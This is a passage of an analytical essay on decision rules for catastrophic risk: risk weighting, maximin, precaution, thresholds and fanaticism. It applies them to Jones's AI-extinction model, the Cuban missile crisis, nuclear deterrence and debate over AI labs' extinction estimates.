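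She applies this to a simplified climate policy. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and otherwise bring them a gain of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent but gives up the gain. The expected utilities are −25 and −100, so unrestricted emissions rank higher. With k = 2.5, the values become about −764 and −248, and limiting emissions is clearly better.

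Buchak admits that she cannot explain why people may complain about too much risk taken on their behalf but not about too much caution. This gap matters when caution also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if a risky technology had gone ahead.

Critics mainly object that risk weighting can lead people to accept a sure loss or turn down a sure gain. Consider two bets on the same coin toss. One wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and the other wins 2 on tails and loses 1 on heads. With r(x) = x², each is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so a person who considers them separately refuses both. Together, they guarantee a gain of 1. Buchak answers that people should evaluate whole courses of action, not isolated choices. This resolves the coin example, but a safety regulator then has to decide which of its many past and future approvals to evaluate together.

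For small risks, the value of k matters less than one might expect. Raising k from 1 to 2.5 lowers the break-even probability only from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500, whereas allowing for a flawed safety argument can change a probability a thousandfold. If using a risk function of this shape changes the verdict on a remote danger, the decision was already close.

### Maximin and precaution

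Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone following it would reject the example because −1,000 is worse than zero, even if the probability of −1,000 were one in a trillion. Buchak considers the rule unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

Its best-known defender, the political philosopher John Rawls, recommended it only for special circumstances. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation when probabilities are unknown, sets out his three conditions:

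- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has little confidence in them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, uses these conditions to identify a core set of cases where precaution is justified. In a later paper, which the essay quotes, he imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds and the extra $50 matters little, taking the $50 option is plainly sensible. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out invented disasters.

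Whether maximin suits the running example therefore depends on where the figure of 0.0006 came from. If it rests on a long record of similar cases, Rawls's first condition fails, and maximin ignores good evidence. If the figure is a guess, the condition may hold. The second condition depends on what the gain of 1 consists of, because a benefit that is small compared with extinction can still be a cure that many people need.

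*'We simply do not know'* rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk, because that objection assumes people always have probabilities to work with. The essay also considers the complaint that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. Anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost next to nothing, but real precautions are usually expensive. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the second condition because stabilising emissions would cost "only" 2 per cent of world production. The essay replies that higher energy prices would cause poverty and unemployment, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and wealth. A society that followed maximin for every conceivable catastrophe could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for less terrible but far more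 likely dangers.

The essay's own position is the most useful for an examiner. It is that maximin is most defensible when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option's best case is hugely better than the other's, and the precaution does not cause very large losses. An examiner can check these conditions with a rough idea of how good and bad the outcomes are, without knowing how likely they are.

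Maximin also cannot rank the options if the same catastrophe is possible without the risky option. Both worst outcomes are then −1,000, and the rule treats them as equal even if one is a hundred times as likely. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make a related objection to applying Rawls's reasoning to climate policy. Rawls imagined one chooser with two well-defined options, one of which was safe enough, but governments have many options that nobody has fully worked out, and some measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

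Easwaran (2026) repairs part of this in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* by letting the risk function go to infinity, which can give the worst outcome priority over everything else. Unlike ordinary maximin, the resulting rule respects stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance for some levels. The rule therefore ranks a smaller chance of a catastrophe above a larger chance of the same catastrophe. It would still reject the running example however small the probability became, so it does not help anyone who finds that part of maximin too extreme.

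People often use "the precautionary principle" as a name for maximin, but the phrase covers several ideas. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* roughly describes the principle as telling decision-makers, at least in some circumstances, to focus on avoiding catastrophe even when running the risk might bring substantial benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the version in treaties and European law is narrower. It mainly concerns the standard of proof, allowing and often recommending action against a danger that scientists have good reason to suspect but have not yet proved.

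The philosopher Daniel Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*: the harm, how much must be known about its cause, and the precaution to take. For a catastrophe, the completed version might read, "If a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead from an activity to human extinction, governments should restrict the activity." Steel also requires the precaution to be proportional, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle doesn't also forbid it, and efficiency requires choosing less costly precautions first. A version that demanded action against any harm not proved impossible would fail the consistency requirement, because nobody can prove that the action itself is harmless.

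*There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single formula captures what careful people do, citing a few navigation practices that do not fit on a scale from weak to strong. This is a good reason not to treat "we took a precautionary approach" as a statement of the rule. An examiner who reads that phrase should fill in Steel's three blanks from the record and check whether the institution applied the same version in other cases.

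### De minimis thresholds

Someone who uses a de minimis threshold treats any probability below it as zero, then applies expected utility to the rest. In the example, the catastrophe's probability of 0.0006 is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the catastrophe is left out of the calculation. There are good practical reasons for such a threshold. Every action has more remote consequences than anyone has time to assess, and estimates of very small probabilities are often worthless. The summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* notes that a threshold also protects people from Pascal's mugging.

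The drawback of the threshold is that severity no longer matters below it. If the loss in the example were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss would be 600 for a gain of 1, and the risk would still be acceptable under the rule. Small differences in the probability estimate can also have large effects, because the catastrophe counts in full at 0.00101 and not at all at 0.00099.

A more serious difficulty is that people can divide one risk into many small ones. Suppose a government approves 1,000 independent projects, each with a 0.0006 chance of causing the catastrophe. Every project passes. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

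1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45 per cent. A single project can be divided in the same way. A danger of 0.6 per cent over ten years is above the threshold, but if officials renew the licence annually, each decision carries only about 0.06 per cent. They could also divide it by cause. A 1 per cent chance of extinction becomes 20 negligible risks if the report lists 20 separate routes to it, each with a probability of 0.05 per cent.

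The obvious remedy is to add up the risks before comparing them with the threshold. This works for a list of causes that all lead to the same catastrophe, because dividing the risk among them is only a matter of presentation. It is harder for separate projects. If the total includes every activity in the world over the next century, it will exceed almost any threshold, and then even a trivial addition will count. If it includes only one company's activities in one year, splitting the work among more companies can bring each total below the threshold without reducing the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's doubt about probability limits in theories of rights. People who think that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights do not recognise a minimum size of harm, so it's unclear why they should recognise a minimum probability.

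A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which dangers to investigate, as long as someone keeps track of the total. But it is a poor reason to dismiss a danger that analysts have already identified and estimated, because by then they have done the work the threshold was meant to save.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Without a threshold, outcomes with tiny probabilities can determine the result. If the example's probability fell to one in a billion but the loss rose to a trillion, the expected loss would be 1,000, and maximising expected utility would mean rejecting the option. Someone could reverse that verdict by describing an equally improbable benefit of a quadrillion, so the decision would depend on who imagined the largest number.

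Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that no rule avoids this without some other drawback. Their argument uses a sequence of gambles that starts with a large, certain benefit. Each step reduces the probability of winning by 1 per cent of its current value and makes the benefit ten times as large. Each step looks like an improvement, since the chance of winning hardly changes and the prize is far better. After 1,375 steps, the chance of winning is below one in a million and the prize is enormous. If every step is an improvement, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last gamble must be better than the certain benefit.

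Every theory therefore has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory holds that at some step an enormously larger prize does not justify a slight increase in risk. A non-transitive theory accepts every step but rejects the conclusion, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* illustrates excessive caution with someone who runs out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and excessive risk-taking with someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark on the strength of a lottery ticket.

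Expected utility is reckless if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes the equivalent for disasters: for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some much greater disaster is worse. Some philosophers defend this view, which is known as fanaticism. One defence is Hayden Wilkinson's "Indology" argument. If there is a ceiling on total value, an extra benefit today is worth less in a world that already contains a lot of good. Whether a gamble is worth taking could then depend on how well people lived in ancient India, although the gamble cannot affect them. Wilkinson finds this absurd, and Beckstead and Thomas discuss a similar dependence on distant places and times.

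These arguments show that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, but many people will prefer them to fanaticism. For an examiner, it matters more whether the verdict depends on this dispute. The verdict in the running example does not, because a probability of 0.0006 is far from tiny and a loss of 1,000 is far from astronomical. If a verdict stays the same when the examiner removes every outcome less likely than, say, one in a billion, critics cannot dismiss it as fanatical. If it changes, whoever reached it should say so and explain why such remote possibilities should affect the verdict.

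### Changing the utility function

An examiner can also keep expected utility as the rule and change how utility depends on the outcomes. Jones (2023) does this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asking how long society should run an advanced AI that raises consumption by g per year and has a probability of about δ per year of causing human extinction.

In the simple model, running the AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). All the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then enjoy the new level of consumption forever, and being dead has a utility of zero. Apart from constants that do not affect the choice, society should therefore maximise

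e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI brings a risk δ of losing u(c), the whole value of being alive at that level of consumption. It also brings extra consumption worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as g/δ is greater than v.

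As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, and gets very different answers depending on γ.

| γ | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction accepted | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
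|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

In the 1 per cent case, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. With log utility, consumption must grow by a factor of about 2.7 to raise v by 1, and by a factor of 55 to raise it by 4. With γ = 2 and current consumption set to 1, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or 1.57. At 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below the current v of 6, so society should never start running the AI.

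In the model, society should use the AI only if the annual risk is below about 1.67 per cent, which is 10 per cent divided by 6. Jones says that the figures of 1 and 2 per cent are made up, and experts' estimates differ by far more than one percentage point. Oddly, with log utility, a safety discovery that cut the annual risk from 2 to 1 per cent would raise the total risk that society should accept from zero to one in three, because people would now think the AI worth using for decades.

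For γ above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and current consumption set at 1, a person's present utility is 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. Jones uses a second model to calculate the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for an AI that immediately made consumption infinite. The gain from 6 to 7 would by itself justify a risk of 1 in 7. However, Jones assumes that the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which would deliver half of that gain, so the limit falls to 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent. With log utility, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is the kind of recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

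The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. If AI halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at 10 per cent growth would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent at γ = 3. In the model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, so they directly offset the risk of death. In Jones's simplified version of the argument, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare, weighting future and present welfare equally, would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to achieve that.

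This result depends on value judgements that many people would reject. The models count additional years for people who already live to 100 as a full substitute for the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. As Jones notes, they also treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse. They leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. The assumption about longer lives also determines how caring more about the distant future affects the acceptable risk. As the discount rate falls towards zero, the acceptable risk does too if the models exclude longer lives, but it can exceed 90 per cent if they include them.

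In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Choosing γ would then partly mean deciding whose attitudes should count. Poorer people gain more from extra income, so they might accept a larger risk than rich people with the same γ.

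### Working out which rule someone used

People seldom name the rule behind a verdict, but their wording may hint at it. Someone who cites expected deaths may be using expected utility, someone who calls a risk "too small to consider" may be using a threshold, and someone who says "we cannot take that chance" may be using maximin. This wording is weak evidence, because people often choose it after they have decided. In Buck's article, Compton's preference for Nazi slavery over any chance of ending mankind sounds like maximin, while the limit of three in a million sounds like a threshold or a break-even probability.

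The examiner learns more by seeing how the verdict changes when the numbers change. They can look at other decisions by the same body or ask its members about hypothetical cases. A few variations on the running example are enough to tell the four rules apart.

| Change to the example | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | Maximin | Threshold of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
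| Probability falls to 0.0004 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Loss rises to 10,000 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Probability rises to 0.002 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A single verdict reveals much less, because different rules and beliefs can produce it. Suppose a committee rejects the original option. Its members may square the probability of success, as in Buchak's rule, use expected utility but think the catastrophe twice as bad, or privately believe that its probability is 0.0012. Each of these gives the option a value of −0.20. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the last one pessimism, because it concerns beliefs, and distinguishes it from cautiousness, which concerns choices. The two call for different replies, because better evidence could change a pessimist's verdict, while a merely cautious person may already agree with the estimate.

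A judgement that appears to follow maximin may also follow another rule. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so bad, or so likely, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating it, so a regulator who bans an activity under those conditions may not have used maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two further motives for concentrating on the worst case, a lack of precise probabilities and a greater concern for bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Someone with only the first motive should change their approach once they have a reliable estimate of the probabilities.

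Risk weighting and a larger loss are especially hard to tell apart when the probability is small, because doubling the weight on the catastrophe has nearly the same effect as doubling its size. One way to distinguish them is to ask how much someone would pay to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 0.0006 to zero, and how much to reduce it from 0.5006 to 0.5. Under expected utility, the two reductions are worth the same. Under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², the first is worth about twice as much. Valuing the first reduction more resembles the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that Buchak's rule can reproduce but expected utility cannot.

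In principle, enough choices would identify a person's decision rule. Buchak proves that preferences that satisfy certain conditions determine a single probability function, a single risk function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. But this requires consistent preferences over a huge range of options, and a committee that has ruled on one experiment has revealed only one preference. Even the full set might not identify the rule. *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), a blog post, accepts the preferences that Buchak's theory permits but denies that risk weighting correctly describes the beliefs and values behind them. One alternative is to count the risk itself among the things a person cares about, which makes a risk attitude part of the utilities.

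Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. According to the theorem, a utility curve that bends enough to explain ordinary caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. This counts against explaining all caution by a high γ, but it does not show what any particular committee was thinking. When the record leaves several explanations open, the examiner should list the combinations of rule, probability and loss that fit the verdict, and ask the committee which of them it would defend.

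## Working out the unstated trade-off

By assuming a decision rule, an examiner can infer something about an author's values from their verdict. Someone who maximises expected utility and knowingly accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe cannot also believe that the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as success would be good. The implied trade-off is the ratio of values to which the verdict commits its author.

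### Inverting the break-even formula

With a safe baseline, an option that gains B if it succeeds and loses L in a catastrophe of probability p passes when pL ≤ (1 − p)B. Dividing both sides by pB gives

L/B ≤ (1 − p)/p.

Anyone who accepts a 1 per cent risk must put the ratio at no more than 99. Accepting a risk therefore sets a maximum for the ratio, and refusing one sets a minimum. A committee that accepts 1 in 10,000 and refuses 1 in 1,000 for the same gain must put the ratio between 999 and 9,999. If the committee states the highest risk it would accept, the examiner can calculate the ratio exactly, because the two sides are equal at that limit.

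Buck's story about Compton gives such a limit, three in a million, although the record leaves it doubtful that he ever held it. At that limit, the end of mankind would be about 333,000 times as bad as the benefit of continuing would be good. That benefit was smaller than the benefit of victory itself, since the Allies might have won without the bomb. If continuing lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points, its benefit was a tenth of the value of preventing that victory for certain, and extinction would be about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. If continuing lowered the chance by only 1 point, extinction would be about 3,300 times as bad.

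These calculations assume that Compton maximised expected utility, believed the probability, and compared the project with a baseline free of the same danger. The last assumption is easy to relax. If the catastrophe has a probability q under the baseline, and p is greater than q, the same algebra gives

L/B ≤ (1 − p)/(p − q).

If the Germans had an even chance of exploding a similar bomb once the Allies stopped, q would be 1.5 in a million and the ratio would double to about 667,000. When p is no greater than q, the option adds no danger, so a person can consistently accept it however bad they think the catastrophe would be.

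### Kennedy's odds

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in the biography *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The formula for a safe baseline then implies that war was at most twice as bad as the blockade's success was good if the odds were one in three, and at most equally bad if they were even.

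The Harvard Gazette (2007) gives an estimate of 100 million deaths from a nuclear war, and credits the odds of war to historians, not to Kennedy. The naive calculation implies that Kennedy thought getting the missiles out of Cuba was at least half as good as those deaths were bad, which is hard to believe of anyone.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats the alternatives as safe. Sorensen recalled that most of Kennedy's advisers pressed him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Decades later, at reunions of officials from both sides, the Americans learned that the Soviets had nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion force, and that the field commanders could fire them without asking Moscow. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, thought the blockade was the dangerous choice and, according to Time, told Kennedy that it would "lead right into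 war" and that the Soviets would not respond to an attack on Cuba. He and Kennedy disagreed about which option made war more likely, and they could have done so while agreeing completely about how terrible a war would be.

The table shows how much depends on that. It assumes that the blockade carried a one in three chance of war.

| Chance of war under the alternative | Highest ratio of L to B that fits the choice |
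|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 33% | 200 |
| One in three or more | No limit |

Kennedy's odds may also describe the whole crisis, in which case much of the danger existed before he chose anything. They also may not refer to an unlimited nuclear war, as the political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023). If only one in ten of the wars Kennedy had in mind had become unlimited, the chance of an unlimited nuclear war would have been about 1 in 30. The ceiling for an unlimited war would then be 29 even against a safe baseline, leaving aside the harm of a more limited war.

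Kennedy's conduct is better evidence of his values than the odds are. According to Nye, interviews with participants 25 years later showed that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred him. As part of the settlement, he also agreed to quietly remove American missiles from Turkey. He would have had less reason to make that concession if he had thought war only twice as bad as success was good.

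### Nuclear deterrence as a choice between two risks

Kennedy's options all risked much the same catastrophe. The Cold War debate about keeping nuclear weapons at all was harder, because each policy was more likely to lead to a different disaster. Deterrence risked nuclear war, while giving up the weapons risked Soviet domination. Let W be the badness of nuclear war and S the badness of domination. If disarmament lowers the chance of war by Δw and raises the chance of domination by Δs, it has the higher expected utility when

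W/S > Δs/Δw.

Suppose that disarmament would cut the chance of nuclear war from 5 to 1 per cent but raise the chance of Soviet domination from 1 to 21 per cent. The 20-point increase in the chance of domination is five times the 4-point reduction in the chance of war. Anyone who accepts these made-up figures, maximises expected utility and still prefers deterrence must therefore think nuclear war at most five times as bad as Soviet domination.

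The philosopher Douglas Lackey made a comparison of this kind in *Missiles and Morals* (1982). He assessed several American strategies by their likely effects on everyone and concluded that unilateral disarmament was best. It would give the Soviet Union more room for aggression but remove any chance of an all-out war between two nuclear powers.

McMahan's *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) makes a similar argument and specifies whose interests it counts. In three separate premises, McMahan holds that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for Americans and their allies, for the Soviets and people in neutral countries, and for future generations. The more of these groups a reader counts, the larger W/S becomes, and the larger the rise in the chance of domination that a given fall in the chance of war can justify. McMahan concludes only that unilateral disarmament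 would be better than the deterrence policy of the time. A much smaller arsenal, just big enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either.

People at the time often reduced the issue to whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan thinks this question is too narrow if it concerns only the speaker's own preference, or even one country's interests. He also argues that people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule would still be free to choose death, whereas a nuclear war would kill many people who would have preferred to live. The argument from liberty therefore favours avoiding the war.

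McMahan's case is weakest in its factual claims. He concedes that a disarmed United States might face nuclear blackmail and that people can only speculate about how likely this is. He expects the danger to be limited, because a nuclear threat would push America to rearm and because the Soviets would struggle to control a large, hostile country. He also accepts that his argument would be less likely to succeed if the risk of war under deterrence were very low, because disarmament could then reduce it only slightly. For example, if that risk were 0.1 per cent, disarmament could lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of domination would then be worth accepting only if war were at least 100 times as bad as domination.

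The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended deterrence with his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes. It applies when people cannot put reliable numbers on the probabilities and values but can confidently rank them. They should then choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka thought nuclear war less likely under deterrence than domination would be under disarmament, so he favoured deterrence even though it carried the greater chance of nuclear war, the worse disaster.

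McMahan replies that this ordering is not enough. Suppose that deterrence carries a 5 per cent chance of war and a 3 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 6 per cent chance of domination. The ordering holds, but the totals are 8 per cent for deterrence and 7 per cent for disarmament, so Kavka's principle favours disarmament. To reach his conclusion, Kavka also has to assume that war under disarmament would be at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

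Adding up the chances of the two disasters gives the same ranking as expected utility with W equal to S. Kavka offered the principle for people who could not say how much worse one disaster was than the other, so equal weights may have seemed neutral. But anyone confident that nuclear war would be many times worse than domination knows enough to object to them, even without an exact ratio.

### Counting future generations

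Nuclear war could cause human extinction and so prevent all future lives, though McMahan notes that most scientists thought extinction unlikely. Carl Sagan and Richard Turco, quoted in Rendall's *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007), suppose that humanity lasts another 10 million years, as a typical successful species might. About a quadrillion people would then have lived in total, or 125,000 times the present population. Even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the expected loss of future lives from each war would be about 125 times the present population. For anyone who counts those lives in full, this expected loss decides the trade-off.

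People disagree about whether to count those who would never be born. Some argue that failing to exist cannot be bad for anyone, because there is nobody for it to be bad for. They think the only reasons to ensure that future generations exist depend on the living, such as the wish to have children. McMahan thinks it is of the utmost moral importance that future generations exist. He uses this to answer another defence of deterrence, that people willing to risk death for their country should also be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. A soldier may accept death on the assumption that others will survive, so it doesn't follow that everyone would agree to risk the deaths of all.

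Rendall, a political scientist, grants for the sake of argument that nuclear weapons make war between great powers unlikely in any given year. If so, people alive now gain security and will probably die before deterrence fails. But if the annual risk stays at 1 per cent, the chance of a nuclear war passes one half after 69 years and approaches certainty over centuries. People born after the war would inherit the damage after receiving little of the protection. The claim that deterrence makes "the United States" safer therefore hides a transfer of risk from one generation of Americans to another.

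Rendall argues that the arrangement fails by three theories of justice. People who did not know when they would be born would not agree to it. It does not leave later generations opportunities as good as those of the present one. In utilitarian terms, centuries of suffering would outweigh the earlier benefits. He asks readers who think their own freedoms are worth the danger whether the Crusaders would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust for Jerusalem.

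This argument faces what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Major policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a world without nuclear weapons would eventually contain different people. Survivors of a nuclear war whose lives were still worth living could not complain that deterrence had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Rendall answers that the same reasoning would also justify squandering the planet's resources, which few people can believe, and that it does not apply to lives that are not worth living.

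Even so, Rendall doesn't recommend complete disarmament. States could rebuild their weapons during a conflict, so a failed attempt to disarm might make a catastrophic war more likely. He proposes instead that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each. He would recommend this even if it made war somewhat more likely in the near future. His reasons are that a smaller war sooner is better than an unlimited one later, and that the generation that enjoys the protection would bear more of the harm.

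Nye rejects the claim that war is inevitable. Repeated coin tosses are independent, but leaders learn. The Cuban crisis frightened them, so war was less likely in 1963 than it had been in 1962. He cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and each year falls to 80 per cent of its previous level, the risks for all time add up to

1% × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 1%/(1 − 0.8) = 5%.

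Nye thinks people can live moral lives with that probability. He argues that the present generation owes its successors roughly equal access to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. He doubts that anyone can add up the interests of unknown people over thousands of years, and he warns that one-sided disarmament could embolden an aggressor and bring the West both communist rule and nuclear war.

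Garwin's total depends on the annual risk falling to about a tenth of its starting level in ten years and continuing to fall. Rendall finds this optimistic even for people who expect international relations to improve. If the risk fell by only 5 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war at some point would be about 18 per cent. Nye is right that the risk need not stay constant, but a defence of deterrence that relies on the risk falling needs evidence that it is falling. Nye himself reports new dangers from cyberattacks and from Russia's threats over Ukraine.

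If Nye simply maximised expected utility and his alternatives carried no risk of war, accepting a 5 per cent risk would imply that nuclear war is at most 19 times as bad as what deterrence gains is good. But his alternatives do carry a risk of war, and he judges motives and means as well as consequences, so that figure would misrepresent his view.

### "Others would build it anyway"

The same questions about baselines arose in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he made this accusation against both companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios'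 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend.

Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction when the alternative is safe must think extinction at most nine times as bad as success would be good. Critics were outraged, and Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* accuses the company's staff of building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction. A ratio of nine is not absurd on some views of the benefits, since larger risks are acceptable in Jones's model if AI greatly lengthens lives. But there are good reasons to doubt that Hubinger's figure commits him to that ratio.

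His figure is the risk from AI in general, whoever builds it, not the risk added by one company or person. It may not be a precise probability either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

The baseline, meaning the risk if Anthropic stopped, matters more. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon described the same thinking at Anthropic, though he rejected it. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 12 per cent if Anthropic stopped and 10 per cent if it continued. Continuing would then lower the risk, so even someone who thinks extinction infinitely bad could favour it.

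The weaker claim that others would build AI anyway gives much less support for taking part. If Anthropic's work raises the chance of extinction from 9.9 to 10 per cent, the ceiling on L/B rises from 9 to 900. But B now stands for only the extra benefit of Anthropic's taking part, and other companies would deliver most of AI's benefits without it. If Anthropic adds only 1 per cent of the total benefit, the ceiling on the ratio of L to that total is about 8, slightly below the original figure. The argument succeeds only if taking part makes the outcome safer, or if Anthropic's share of the benefit is much larger than its share of the risk.

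The same holds for an individual. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for joining a laboratory because somebody else would take the job rests on three assumptions: that the newcomer won't speed up AI more than the person who would otherwise have had the job, will make it safer, and has no better way to help from outside. The post disputes the second assumption, arguing that companies put safety research to commercial use. Training models on human feedback, for example, also made chatbots easier to sell. It disputes the third by arguing that many policymakers are privately worried and might act in a crisis. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a less flattering explanation, in which an engineer expects to have little effect on the danger and meanwhile enjoys the money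 and status.

Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* sets out a more ambitious defence. Many researchers believe that the first superintelligence will be able to stop all its rivals, so who builds it matters enormously. Many also think that humanity cannot survive in the long run without a superintelligence's help. If the first belief is true, a careful company could greatly lower the risk by building the first one. If the second is true, the risk of extinction is large even if nobody builds one. Both beliefs are coherent, but a company's confidence that it is the careful one deserves the same scrutiny as any other safety claim, and Hubinger's admission that the company lacks a plan counts against that confidence.

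The baseline also depends on who is choosing. One company may have to take its rivals' conduct as given, but governments or all the companies acting together do not. If a joint pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 1 per cent, the companies as a group can justify continuing only if extinction is at most ten times as bad as success would be good. Every company could be right that its rivals would continue, even though each gives the others their reason to continue. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of development. The more feasible such an agreement is, the less companies can treat "others would build it" as a fixed fact. Coxon made a similar point when he asked researchers whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening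 anyway" or to call for different conditions.

Companies also have options besides racing ahead and giving up. Newport thinks the danger comes mainly from AI agents that work unsupervised for days with powerful hacking tools. He believes companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue. If he is right, companies gain little by continuing as before compared with the best alternative, and the risk is much harder to justify. However, he doesn't believe such agents could become superintelligent, so his remedy may not satisfy people who fear extinction.

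### Is the implied ratio a real preference?

An implied ratio describes a choice under certain assumptions, and the person who made the choice may not recognise the ratio as a statement of what they value. For example, *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) describes an experiment in which the economist Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, of which one was deadly. In 1998 about half refused.

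If utility is proportional to money, a person who refuses values their life at more than

$220,000/10⁻⁹ = $220 trillion.

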